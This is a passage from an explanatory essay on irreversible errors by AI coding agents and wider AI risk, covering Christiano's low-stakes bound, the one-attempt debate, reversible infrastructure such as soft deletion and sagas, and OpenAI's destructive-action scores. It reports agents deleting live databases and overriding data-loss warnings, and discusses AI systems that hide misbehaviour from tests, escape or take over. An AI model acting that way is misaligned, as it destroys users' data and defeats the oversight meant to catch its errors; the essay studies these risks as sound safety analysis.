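The proof works only if the problem is convex, which means roughly that it is shaped like a single bowl, where every path downhill ends at the bottom. Training neural networks, including the models behind coding agents, is not a convex problem, and it can get stuck at a solution worse than the best one. The rest of Christiano's argument is therefore heuristic. He suggests comparing the system with the best model that training could have found, and expects a similar bound to hold. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method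 must already explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, which is most of what the bound requires.

Christiano also simplifies the argument by working through only the case k = 1 and by assuming a perfect objective, although nobody can calculate the true value of a decision whose effects take years to appear. He thought the experiments he knew of broadly fitted the theory, but was prepared to revise his view if other experiments did not.

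The bound leaves out a constant factor. Setting it to one shows how the quantities interact:

| Largest loss from one decision (ρ) | Delay (k) | Decisions (T) | Bound (ρk√T) | Total at stake | Bound as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | One tenth |
| 1 | 100 | 4,000,000 | 200,000 | 4,000,000 | One twentieth |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | All of it |
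| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 times the total |

When each decision can lose only a little, the system does relatively better the longer it runs. But the possible loss has to be very small. If a single decision can lose ten units, a hundred-thousandth of the total, the bound already equals the total. If one decision can destroy the whole million, the bound is useless even with faster retraining, because at k = 1 it is still a thousand times the total.

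When the bound on the loss is useless, the ability to learn from mistakes is no longer a reason to expect a good result. The system may still succeed, because the bound is only an upper limit on the loss.

### A branch and a credential

Coding agents do much of their work on a Git branch, a separate line of changes that leaves the main version of the project alone. This work is close to low-stakes, because if the agent writes a bad function, a reviewer spends ten minutes finding the fault and the agent tries again. But the stakes depend on what the agent can reach, however harmless its task sounds. At PocketOS, the agent's task had nothing to do with deletion, but it had a credential that could delete the company's data. Even work on a branch is high-stakes if the project's tests can connect to the live database, which is how Bruno Lemos lost his table of users.

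Companies that use coding agents usually can't retrain them, but they can write a new instruction after each failure. This works for faults like badly formatted dates, but the instruction comes too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of the customer records. Learning theorists have studied an alternative, in which the agent asks for help before making a decision it could not recover from. The companies that make the models can retrain them, but the relevant delay is the number of decisions the agent makes before the fix, not the number of days. A popular agent may make millions of decisions between the first report of a fault and the release that fixes it.

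Being able to undo each step is also not enough if nobody notices the error. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change happens in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI could still cause enormous trouble there if people didn't understand what it was doing, because things could get worse over a thousand small steps without anyone seeing what was wrong with any of them. The same can happen in a software project. A team can use Git to revert any change an agent made in the past two years, but only someone who understands the changes can tell which ones to revert.

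One reader of Christiano's proposal later argued that existing techniques are good enough to consider the low-stakes problem solved, and that the search for a good objective is therefore mostly over. The reader cites growing evidence without describing it, and adds that predictions of AI disaster now rely more on sudden, irreversible acts by deceptive systems. That change in the predictions shows little about whether anyone has solved the easier, low-stakes problem. The slow deterioration Christiano describes is another reason for doubt, since people can't confirm that an AI's average behaviour is good if they don't understand it.

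The database deletions don't refute the claim, however, because an agent that does a thousand tasks well and then wipes one database may still have an excellent average. If the reader is right, the view that stakes make the difference becomes stronger, since most of the remaining danger then comes from rare decisions that barely affect the average.

### The one-attempt argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the argument to its extreme in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book about superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, divides the future into two periods. In the first, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, so developers can watch it misbehave and fix it. In the second, some AI or group of AIs could kill everyone if it preferred to, and a failure would leave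 nobody to learn from it. Developers have to make the AI safe in the first period and rely on it to stay safe in the second, where their methods have not been tested.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that better tests can't close this gap. They compare the problem to making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of a country after trying him out as mock dictator of a town. The townspeople are watching Bob and can throw him out, so his good behaviour there shows little about what he would do with an army. Developers could try to fool a weaker AI into believing it had a real chance to seize power, but an AI that falls for the trick differs from one that can recognise a real chance. Predicting the second AI's behaviour from the first's depends on an untested theory of how artificial minds change as they become more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that researchers should stop pushing AI forward.

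Proponents of this view take their main engineering example from space probes, which nobody can reach to repair. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, describes the Viking 1 lander, which NASA built to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, six years after the landing, engineers sent an update to protect the lander's ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no further updates, including a correction, and NASA never regained contact. A company that keeps its backups on the same volume as its database runs the same risk, that one error will destroy the means of correcting it.

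Another probe, Mars Observer, cost $813 million. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days in flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidiser vapours probably leaked past a valve, built up in the fuel lines over eleven months and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test a probe in a vacuum chamber, but it could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on the ground. Amazon's staging servers could not fully reproduce real operating conditions either, but Amazon could try again after a failure.

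Yudkowsky contrasts this with programming, where people can rewrite a line of code and run the program again. He thinks programmers would achieve much less if they could compile their code, turning it into a runnable program, only once. To the objection that people survive many small errors in any large project, he replies that they may not get another try if the whole project fails. A company can redesign a running shoe as often as it likes, but its founders will probably run out of money if the company fails. France could keep fighting after losing many skirmishes in 1940, but it could not restart the campaign once it had lost.

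An AI might also behave differently because it can tell that conditions have changed, which a space probe cannot do. This makes the argument harder to dismiss than the engineering analogies alone would. Those analogies are somewhat selective. Barak (2025) points out in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that the book never mentions the nuclear reactors that worked or the spacecraft that returned safely.

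### Even an easy problem may allow only one attempt

Some researchers hope that alignment will be about as hard as building the steam engine, a comparison from a chart by the AI researcher Chris Olah. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that the steam engine's inventors could fail and try again. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and others improved on it for decades. In 1769, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which pumps had never needed, and is said to have crashed it into a wall. The essay asks readers to imagine designing that vehicle in 1765, knowing they will die if they get it wrong.

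In the essay's main scenario, developers align an AI that is almost powerful enough to kill everyone, then build a stronger one. Their methods need only small changes to work on the new AI, but it is clever enough to pass the tests that caught its predecessor's faults, and it escapes before anyone can make those changes. In another scenario, the developers know how to align the AI but skip the work because they fear a competitor will finish first.

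Several readers objected that the comparison assumes away the problem. One took "steam-engine world" to mean a world in which people don't have to succeed the first time. Another took Olah's chart to measure only the total effort required, regardless of how people spend it. On that reading, the essay makes a fair point, because even a modest amount of work can be dangerous if all of it has to be right at once.

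The more serious objection is that the scenarios show how a disaster could happen without establishing how often it would. The essay's full title ends with "then we likely still die", but a reader noted that new failures could appear at every step without being likely at any particular one. The author puts the chance of extinction at roughly 10% if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence, but considers it unlikely that they will carry over. That doubt rests on the claim that people can't predict how something cleverer than they are will think. This seems hasty, because parents often have a fair idea of the character of a child who outgrows them intellectually, even though they can't predict the child's thoughts.

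### How much people can learn beforehand

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that the first critical attempt must succeed but argues that people can learn before it. For example, researchers can study small models of alignment failures and work toward standards they cannot yet meet for understanding a model's internal workings. He thinks the greater difficulty is institutional. Companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so no obvious failure will force them to solve it in time.

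Yudkowsky denies claiming that earlier systems teach nothing, and complains bitterly about people who say he did. If he is right, the two sides disagree mainly about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still apply to stronger ones.

*On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) argues that an attempt that allows no second try is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. A person who sips from a new bottle of water could not learn from the mistake if it contained deadly poison, but nobody worries about this because poison is very unlikely. People have also done some difficult things on the first try, such as landing on the Moon, by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith thinks much of the worry about AI comes from doubt that any safe conditions will be similar enough.

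Barak expects them to be similar because progress is continuous. In his version of the story, many generations of Bob work first as interns, then junior staff, then managers, and perhaps mayors. For the disaster to come as a surprise, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He expects increasingly large failures along the way, which would give people "more than one chance to get it right". If disaster still happens, he thinks it will be because people wasted all of those chances.

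In the discussion of Barak's review, one commenter argues that even if failures progress gradually from survivable to fatal, lessons from the survivable ones must still apply to the fatal ones. Another notes that developers may improve their monitoring after every failure they catch, but the final test of that monitoring will come only with an AI that can really take over. A third replies that the two situations might be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. This last reply seems right as far as it goes, because the fact that conditions will change doesn't show how much the change matters.

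*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* applies a version of Barak's argument to particular models. It argues that developers only have to get from each model to the next, so the methods that aligned GPT-3 don't need to work on GPT-5.4. A critic in the comments replies that developers' published assessments justify less and less confidence with each new model, because many of their tests work only because the models cannot yet conceal misbehaviour. Moving in small steps therefore offers little reassurance if the tests become less reliable along the way.

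Developers do have a kind of undo during training. Under a 2025 proposal on Anthropic's alignment blog, they would audit a model repeatedly as they build it. If they found signs of misalignment, they would rewind the later stages of training, use what they had learned and try again. This makes many errors reversible if the audit catches them before the model can do serious harm.

A test can miss a coding agent's error even when the agent hides nothing. The cleanup that emptied Lemos's live database would have looked correct in any number of runs on a test database, because there it would not have been an error. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that success under safe conditions can be weak evidence, though the reason here involves neither power nor deception.

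### Gradual deployment and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) doubt that anyone would put an untested system in a position to do catastrophic harm. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people kept control of them. They argue that a system has to perform reliably on less important decisions before an organisation lets it make important ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would soon be withdrawn for repair.

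Narayanan and Kapoor give evidence that caution slows adoption where errors can do serious harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because companies could not safely let them learn by crashing. Hospitals found that a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases, though it had done well in its developer's tests. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to regulators, such as those for medical devices.

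Coding agents don't fit this description well. Nobody at PocketOS decided that the agent was reliable enough to be allowed to delete production data, and no regulator checks whether a small firm's agent has a good enough record to access its customer database. Replit, Railway and Amazon did tighten their safeguards, but only after the incidents.

More broadly, the essay recommends resilience, which means preparing to limit harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this because they think nobody can identify all of AI's risks before people start using it. They also want most defences to sit outside the model. An AI that writes a persuasive email won't always have the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so email filters and browser warnings have to catch the fraud. By the same reasoning, a company should protect its database with narrow permissions and separate backups,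 whatever it thinks of the agent's judgement.

Resilience also partly addresses Christiano's worry about slow deterioration. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they should have made clearer that resilience applies to diffuse harms as well as sudden ones. But recovery requires survivors, so resilience can't address Yudkowsky and Soares's concern if they are right about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that making AI widely available may help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

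### Final errors and fatal ones

Arguments about undo often combine the claim that some errors are irreversible with the claim that the first such error will kill everyone. Yudkowsky separates these claims when he discusses the loss of Mars Observer. The loss was irreversible for the managers who had staked part of their careers on the probe, but not for humanity, and NASA could still build other probes.

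If an error is final but local, other people can learn from it, and those at risk can limit the damage beforehand with backups, insurance or narrower permissions. If the first error is fatal to everyone, people have to avoid making it or prevent the situation in which it could happen. Carlsmith recommends the second approach for the most extreme case, by ensuring that no single AI is ever in a position to take over the world. He expects it to be harder to keep a group of AIs from having that power, especially if people need some AIs to restrain others. Keeping AIs out of that position resembles limiting a coding agent's permissions, since in both cases safety doesn't depend on the AI making the right choice.

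Whether a deletion is low-stakes also depends on whether the loss is measured for one customer or across all of them. Suppose 10,000 companies with equally valuable data use the same agent, and it permanently destroys one company's data. That company has lost all its data, but the group has lost only one ten-thousandth of its total. The agent's maker can treat the loss as one mistake among many and improve the next version, so it may reasonably accept a failure rate that an individual customer would not.

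Even the maker's calculation fails if many agents make the same mistake at once. In discussing takeover, Carlsmith notes that AIs could jointly disempower people by acting within a short period, even without coordinating. On a far smaller scale, several users of GPT-5.6 Sol lost files within days of its release because they were all using the same model. Losses that look small individually can add up to a large loss before anyone can retrain the model.

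The deletions by coding agents are good evidence that errors can be final for the people they affect, but almost no evidence that a future AI's first serious error would kill everyone. Barak's argument that there will be many chances may well be true of humanity, but it doesn't apply to a company that has already lost its only customer database.

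## The view that live systems can be made reversible

A company that loses its only customer database can't recover it, but many engineers would ask why one command was able to destroy it. In their view, whether an agent's errors are permanent depends on how people build the systems around it, and they could build those systems so that almost every error can be undone.

Madden (2026) leads the team that makes Prisma, the tool an agent used to empty 22 live tables in July. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden writes that such disasters "aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures." Database tools have long been built for users who know what they are doing, and Madden thinks agents fall into the same traps as beginners, only faster. Amazon blamed permissions for the Kiro outage, calling it "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

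Both companies have an interest in these explanations. Madden's post promotes Prisma 8, a new version designed to be safe for agents, though Madden's claim is at least partly an admission, since earlier versions of Prisma come first on the list of faulty tools. Amazon sells Kiro and would rather customers blamed a permission setting than the agent. But the engineers' proposal doesn't depend on whether a careful person would have made the same mistakes, because the reason for an agent's error matters much less if the agent can't reach the database or if someone can restore what it deletes.

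### What Railway changed

Before the PocketOS deletion, Railway offered two ways to delete a volume. Customers who used the dashboard, the web page where they manage their systems, had 48 hours to cancel a deletion before it took effect. Deletions made through the API, which programs use, took effect immediately. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts, such as those that release new code, had always relied on the API acting immediately. A script sends its token and the name of an operation, and Railway carries out the operation.

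The difference makes sense if people click the wrong button and scripts do what their authors intended. An agent fits neither description, because it sends requests the way a script does but decides what to request as it goes. Railway now soft-deletes volumes for 48 hours however the request arrives, and it also delays deleting their backups.

The delay protects only against deletion of the volume itself. If an agent logs in to the database and drops every table, the volume still exists and there is no deletion to cancel. Railway's documentation page *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so the delay may not cover every way of emptying a volume.

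Railway has four kinds of token. An account token works on everything the customer has, a workspace token on one workspace, and a project token on one project or one environment within it, such as staging. The fourth kind, OAuth, lets a customer grant chosen permissions to an outside application. The first three limit where a token works but not what its holder can do there, so a token for production can delete production's volumes.

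Railway also has staged changes, which collect proposed alterations, such as removing a database, and show the customer what they would do. The alterations take effect only when someone presses "Deploy". This feature enforces plan review, at least for changes that go through it, and Railway's own agent stages every destructive operation this way. Restoring a backup works similarly. Railway attaches the restored volume in place of the current one, keeps the current one detached, and waits for the customer's approval. A customer who restores the wrong backup can therefore return to the previous volume.

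Railway advises customers to export the database every night and store the exports off-site, because nothing else under the customer's control survives the deletion of a whole project. Storing thirty nightly exports of 10 GB each would cost about $4.50 a month at Railway's price of $0.015 per gigabyte per month. The exports only help if the agent can't delete them too, so a customer who keeps an account-wide token on the agent's machine would do better to store them with another company.

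### How Prisma 8 removes dangerous commands

A migration is a change to a database's structure (its tables, their columns and the links between them). Older versions of the database tool Prisma had a command, `prisma migrate reset`, that emptied the database so that a developer could start again. It was meant for test copies, but Prisma showed an error message recommending it whenever the database got into a state the tool couldn't handle.

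Other commands, in Prisma and its competitors, reshape a database to match the code and delete any data that no longer fits. They print a warning first. But when the warning stops a program that is running unattended, the error message includes the option that disables the warning, and an agent trying to finish its task may use it. Madden mentions a request to change one field that ended with 87 dropped tables because the project's settings pointed to the production database.

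Prisma 8 is designed to replace written rules like this warning with enforced limits. It has no reset command. Developers write a description, called a contract, of every table and column the application depends on, and the tool changes the database to match. To empty the database this way, someone would have to empty the contract first, which a reviewer would probably notice.

Prisma 8 also plans migrations without connecting to any database. It compares two versions of the contract, which are text, and has no shadow database. Older versions wipe this disposable database before planning a migration, then replay every past migration in it to work out what the real database should look like. Hosting companies often don't let Prisma create a shadow database automatically, so the developer has to supply an address. If that address is the live database's, the older versions wipe the live database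 at the start of the run without asking. The Supabase developer lost live data this way.

Each database also has a marker recording which version of the contract it matches. Each migration specifies a starting version and a resulting version, and Prisma won't run it unless the database's marker matches the starting version. Madden says this stops a migration sent to the wrong address, but it does so only if the intended database and the actual one are at different versions. A good staging copy is usually at the same version as production just before a release, so a migration meant for staging but sent to production would run.

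Every operation in a migration has its own checks. To add a phone column to a table of users, Prisma first confirms that the column is missing, then adds it and confirms that it exists. If the last check fails, Prisma abandons the whole migration and leaves the database as it was. However, an operation that nobody should have ordered can still pass these checks. If the shop's developer had used Prisma 8 to drop the delivery notes column, the tool would have confirmed that the column was there, removed it, and confirmed that it was gone.

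Prisma protects against that kind of error by asking for consent. It labels each operation as adding to the database, loosening a restriction, changing data or destroying something. When the command for updating a development database would destroy data, it stops and lists what would be lost. The user can accept the list with the option `-y`, which covers only the operations on it. With the older option, `--accept-data-loss`, the user agreed to whatever the command destroyed. The change is a real improvement for a person who reads the list. But an agent can also type `-y`, so the list limits the damage from a careless approval without ensuring that a person gives it.

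### Undoing an order and a payment

Prisma's checks deal with the structure of one database. Engineers have more general ways to undo changes to live systems, and the example of a single order shows what each covers.

A customer buys a lamp for £40. The shop's software reserves one, charges the customer's card, books a courier and emails a confirmation. The reservation is a row in the shop's own database, but the other steps involve a payment company, a courier and the customer. The shop asks an agent to change how the software records payments.

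The agent can start on a database branch, a separate version of the database that it can alter freely. A branch takes up little space because it uses copy-on-write, which shares unchanged data with the original and stores only the changes. Neon, a hosted database, starts a branch from a point in its log of changes, and the two histories continue separately from there. Dolt, another database, treats a branch as a pointer to a saved version, as Git does. If the agent mistakenly marks every order as unpaid, it can delete the branch and try again without the error reaching production.

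The branch copies the database but not the payment company's systems. If the agent runs the shop's software against the branch with the live payment key, the software will charge real cards for orders marked unpaid in the branch. If the agent's change works, it still has to be moved into production, where customers have placed new orders in the meantime. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) reports that only Dolt fully supports comparing and merging branches. With Neon, the agent would have to run the migration again on the live database.

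Ang and colleagues tested six ways of branching on five kinds of agent work, and none completed all five within two hours. Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports a related test in which Neon finished 3% of a 1,000-step search and Dolt's PostgreSQL-compatible version finished 17%. These results are poor for agents that explore hundreds of alternatives at once, but they matter less to the shop, which needs one branch for one migration. Dolt did complete the software development workload.

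Suppose the agent's mistake reaches production at 14:00. Point-in-time recovery lets engineers restore the correct payment records from 13:59, and Railway keeps the necessary logs for about four weeks. But if nobody notices until 14:20, the shop's software may already have seen the lamp order marked as unpaid and charged the card again. Recovery would change the record back to "paid", but the customer would still have been charged twice, for a total of £80.

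Restoring the agent to an earlier point can cause the same problem. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that the agent may then repeat payments it has already made. Ordinary software avoids this by attaching a key to each request so the payment company can ignore duplicates. But an agent writes its request afresh each time, so a key derived from the first version may not match one derived from the second.

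The second charge needs a compensating action, in this case a refund of £40. A saga, which runs a long job as small transactions, prepares such actions in advance:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve the lamp | Release the lamp |
| 2 | Charge £40 | Refund £40 |
| 3 | Book the courier | Cancel the courier |
| 4 | Email the confirmation | None; a correction can follow |

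If the courier booking fails, the software refunds the £40 and then releases the lamp. Chang and Geng (2025) give the general rule in *SagaLLM*. If step T_j fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the earlier steps in reverse order, C_(j−1), …, C_2, C_1, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The shop sends the email last so that it goes out only if everything else has worked.

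Companies don't have to build this from scratch, since workflow products such as AWS Step Functions already support sagas. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends sorting agents' actions by whether a later action can compensate for them, and requiring explicit permission when none can. It also warns that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's actions may interfere with another's.

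### Research systems that give agents an undo

A programmer writing an ordinary saga has to know the steps beforehand, but an agent chooses them as it works. Researchers have therefore tried to build undo into the software that carries out an agent's actions.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal in *GoEX*. They argued that people find it easier to judge what an agent has done than to check code before it runs, so the agent should act first and a person should be able to reverse the result. For example, the system could copy an email before deleting it. For actions that cannot be undone, they recommended "damage confinement", such as letting an agent read email but not send it. They acknowledged that keeping many earlier states could require a lot of memory and computing power.

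STRATUS, a group of agents that repair failing cloud services, shows that undo can make agents more capable as well as safer. As Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe it, the system records the state of the service before each repair and then runs at most 20 commands. It measures how bad things are with a severity score:

μ = w₁ × (number of alerts) + w₂ × (number of broken service guarantees) + w₃ × (number of unhealthy machines)

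The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers that set how much each kind of trouble counts. If the score is no higher after the repair than before, STRATUS keeps the change. Otherwise it goes through a list of its actions and reverses them, latest first. In one example, a bad repair raises the score from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS undoes it and the score returns to 15. STRATUS blocks actions that can't be undone or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

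STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems (69.2%) using OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model that is now old. It solved two (15.4%) with only one attempt per problem, and three (23.1%) when it could retry but not undo. Retrying helped very little unless the agent could first undo its failed attempt. The full system was slow, averaging more than 13 minutes per problem, compared with 73 seconds for a single attempt.

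The researchers prove that STRATUS never leaves a service with a higher severity score than it started with. The proof depends on every undo restoring the earlier state exactly, which they acknowledge is hard for an application's own data and for outside services. Serious damage also may not raise the score. An agent that overwrites every customer's address may cause no alerts and no unhealthy machines, in which case STRATUS would keep the change.

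Robust Agent Compensation (RAC) applies sagas to agents that choose their steps as they go. It logs every action and looks up the action that reverses it. For example, the reverse of booking a flight is cancelling it. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) tested RAC in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* by asking an agent to book flights for three people and making the third booking fail. To succeed, the agent had to cancel the first two bookings.

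RAC succeeded in two runs out of three, SagaLLM in one, and ordinary agents in none, even with written instructions on how to recover. When Perera and colleagues switched to a more advanced model, GPT-5.4, all four approaches failed every time, which they attributed to hallucination. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and the comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM, because its published code didn't work and the researchers had to rebuild parts of it. Still, none of the systems could reliably cancel two bookings, which is not a hard task.

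In those tests, RAC used a language model to find the right compensating action. Developers can pair actions with compensating actions themselves, which is probably wiser. If RAC finds no compensating action, it treats the original action as having no lasting effects. This is wrong for deletions, because the lack of an undo is the best reason for caution. STRATUS blocks actions that have no undo, which is much safer.

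Compensation is no help with an email that has already gone out. Atomix, described by Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, therefore sorts actions before running them. It carries out reversible ones immediately and compensates for them if the task fails. It saves up actions that can wait, such as writing local files, and it holds back irreversible ones until the rest of the task has succeeded. The researchers set up 500 tasks that should have ended without an email being sent, and counted how many emails escaped:

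| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| Returning to a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with email wrongly classified | 300 |

All the methods delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older techniques also blocked every wrong email, but they required programmers to write more code for each tool. The last row shows how much Atomix depends on someone classifying the actions correctly. When a task involves two irreversible actions, the first may succeed and the second fail, in which case Atomix can only report what happened.

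*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that similarly holds back the effects of an entire task. The system makes local changes in a hidden copy, keeps outgoing messages in an outbox, and checks everything together before releasing any of it. This catches problems that no single step reveals, such as an agent reading a password in a log, summarising the log and then posting the summary to colleagues. In 45 risky tasks, ordinary execution let a forbidden effect through every time. Checks modelled on existing defences prevented this in 14 tasks, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. Undoing the local changes took about 4 milliseconds.

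Few agent systems have anything comparable. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of agents that keep running and remember past work, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### The PocketOS deletion under the new rules

Suppose the PocketOS agent made the same choices today. It finds a credential mismatch in staging and decides to delete a volume. Railway's and Prisma's new rules don't prevent that decision. It then searches the files and finds a token. Railway offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens that aren't stored on disk, but Crane had created this token to manage web domains, so it would probably still be in the files.

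Limiting the token to one environment might not have prevented the deletion. A staging token could not have deleted the production volume, but Crane needed to manage domains, presumably the ones that customers visit, and those belong to production. A token that could manage them without being able to delete production's volumes would have to be limited by operation. Crane demanded such tokens afterwards, but Railway's account, workspace and project tokens don't provide that limit.

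Staged changes would not have stopped the request either, because the agent sent it straight to the API. Prisma 8 would not have stopped it because the agent deleted the disk that held the database without using a database tool. A system such as STRATUS would have blocked the deletion, but only if the agent had to send its commands through that system.

Soft deletion would have saved the data, even though the agent would have made the same error. Railway would have accepted the request and scheduled the volume and its backups for deletion 48 hours later. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which would have left almost two days to cancel. The rental firms might have lost their booking system for a while on Friday, but they would have had their reservations on Saturday morning.

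A 48-hour recovery window helps only if somebody notices the loss in time. The agent deleted the volume on a Friday afternoon, so a company that closed for the weekend might not have discovered the loss until Monday, after the window had ended. A nightly off-site export would then have been the customer's best protection, though up to a day's bookings would still have been lost.

### When the agent can go round the safe path

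Every safeguard that checks an agent's commands can fail if the agent has another way to reach the system. Madden concedes this about Prisma 8: "No tool can physically stop a process that holds those keys" from connecting to the database directly. Prisma would detect a change to the database's structure the next time someone ran a check, but presumably not an emptied table, since the structure would be the same. Atomix has the same weakness because it covers only actions that pass through its adapters.

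The obvious solution is to withhold the database keys from the agent. In July, Madden announced a service for databases hosted by Prisma that lets the agent request a migration but not carry it out. The service can first try the migration on a copy of the production database, and it takes a backup before running the migration on production. In 2024, Patil and colleagues similarly suggested giving the model a dummy key so that it never sees the real one. Such designs combine Prisma's diagnosis with Amazon's, since a safe tool protects a database only if permissions block unsafe ways of changing it.

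Restricting permissions can't prevent every error. An agent whose job is to remove old customer records needs permission to delete customer records, and it may choose the wrong ones. Undo is most valuable in cases like this, where the agent can't do its job without the dangerous permission.

### What delay costs

Waiting periods add little to storage costs for a company that rarely deletes anything, but they add more when agents create and discard databases all day. Under a 48-hour rule, a team that deletes 200 test databases a day, each of 5 GB, would be storing about 2,000 GB of deleted data at any time. The team could exempt test databases from the delay, but a live database mislabelled as a test database would then lose its protection. Several of the agents that destroyed live data had mistaken it for test data or a disposable copy.

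Sometimes people also need to delete data immediately. If a company has accidentally published customers' passwords, it doesn't want another copy to remain available for two days. Holding back irreversible actions can also make a customer wait for a confirmation email until the agent has finished everything else. For most businesses, these drawbacks seem minor compared with losing three months of bookings. But they give teams a reason to switch the safeguards off, and an agent that is allowed to change settings may do the same.

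### Staging has to be separate

All of this assumes that a mistake in staging won't affect production. Replit's separation of test databases from live ones is a good start, but a staging system can still share a password, a storage volume or a payment account with production. A database branch made from live data also contains real customers' email addresses, so a test of the shop's confirmation emails could send messages to all of those customers.

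Even specialists can fail to separate test systems from live ones. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI affected another company's systems. A team can check its own separation by listing every credential and network connection in the staging system and trying each one against production. If any of them works, an agent in staging has production access, whatever the team has told it.

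## The view that the agent must recognise what cannot be undone

Narrow permissions, safer tools and soft deletion still leave some errors that nobody can undo, such as a message sent to the wrong customers. Model developers therefore also try to change the agent so that it notices when a step can't be reversed and stops before taking it.

The clearest statement of this view is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's own report on how it tested the model. OpenAI observes that some restrictions go unstated and argues that a good model should often "just know" to leave something alone, whether or not anything prevents it from acting. It regards the model's alignment as the main protection against harm and monitoring as an extra layer.

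A good argument for this view is that whether a command can be undone often depends on facts outside the command. For example, `git reset --hard` returns a project's files to a saved version. Little is lost if everyone has saved their work to Git, but if a colleague has been editing all morning without saving a version, the command destroys that work. A filter that checks only the command can't distinguish these cases, but an agent that has read the conversation and looked at the files might.

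To stop before making an error that cannot be undone, the agent has to know what the command does and what it will act on. It also has to hold back when going ahead would finish the task sooner. Most of the agents that deleted live data apparently lacked the knowledge, and more restraint would not have supplied it. Developers' tests don't always distinguish ignorance from lack of restraint, although the two need different remedies.

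### Teaching Codex to leave a user's edits alone

OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made while the models were working. Suppose an agent is rewriting a shop's checkout page when the shop's developer corrects a price in the same file. The agent finds text it didn't write and can return to a version it recognises by restoring the last one saved in Git. But that erases the correction, which was never saved in Git.

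OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes training meant to prevent this. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. A simulated user made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent earned a reward if it did not revert them during the task.

The agent could earn the reward without working out whether anyone could have recovered the edits. The training therefore teaches respect for other people's work more directly than it teaches an agent to recognise what cannot be undone. Other people's work is often also what cannot be recovered, since an unsaved edit is one of the few things in a programming project that nobody can get back.

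OpenAI also built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The scores in the table come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The last two columns cover a harder test, in which the agent had to undo its own changes after a long session without disturbing the user's. Higher scores are better.

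| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Undoes its own work perfectly | Preserves the user's work while undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 (April), 0.88 (July) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
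| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | – | – |

GPT-5.3-Codex made the largest single gain, but training with a simulated user may not explain all of it. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.2-Codex in the same way, and that model scored only 0.01 more than its predecessor. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex command-line tool telling the agent to clear up conflicting edits with the user before proceeding, which may explain part of the gain.

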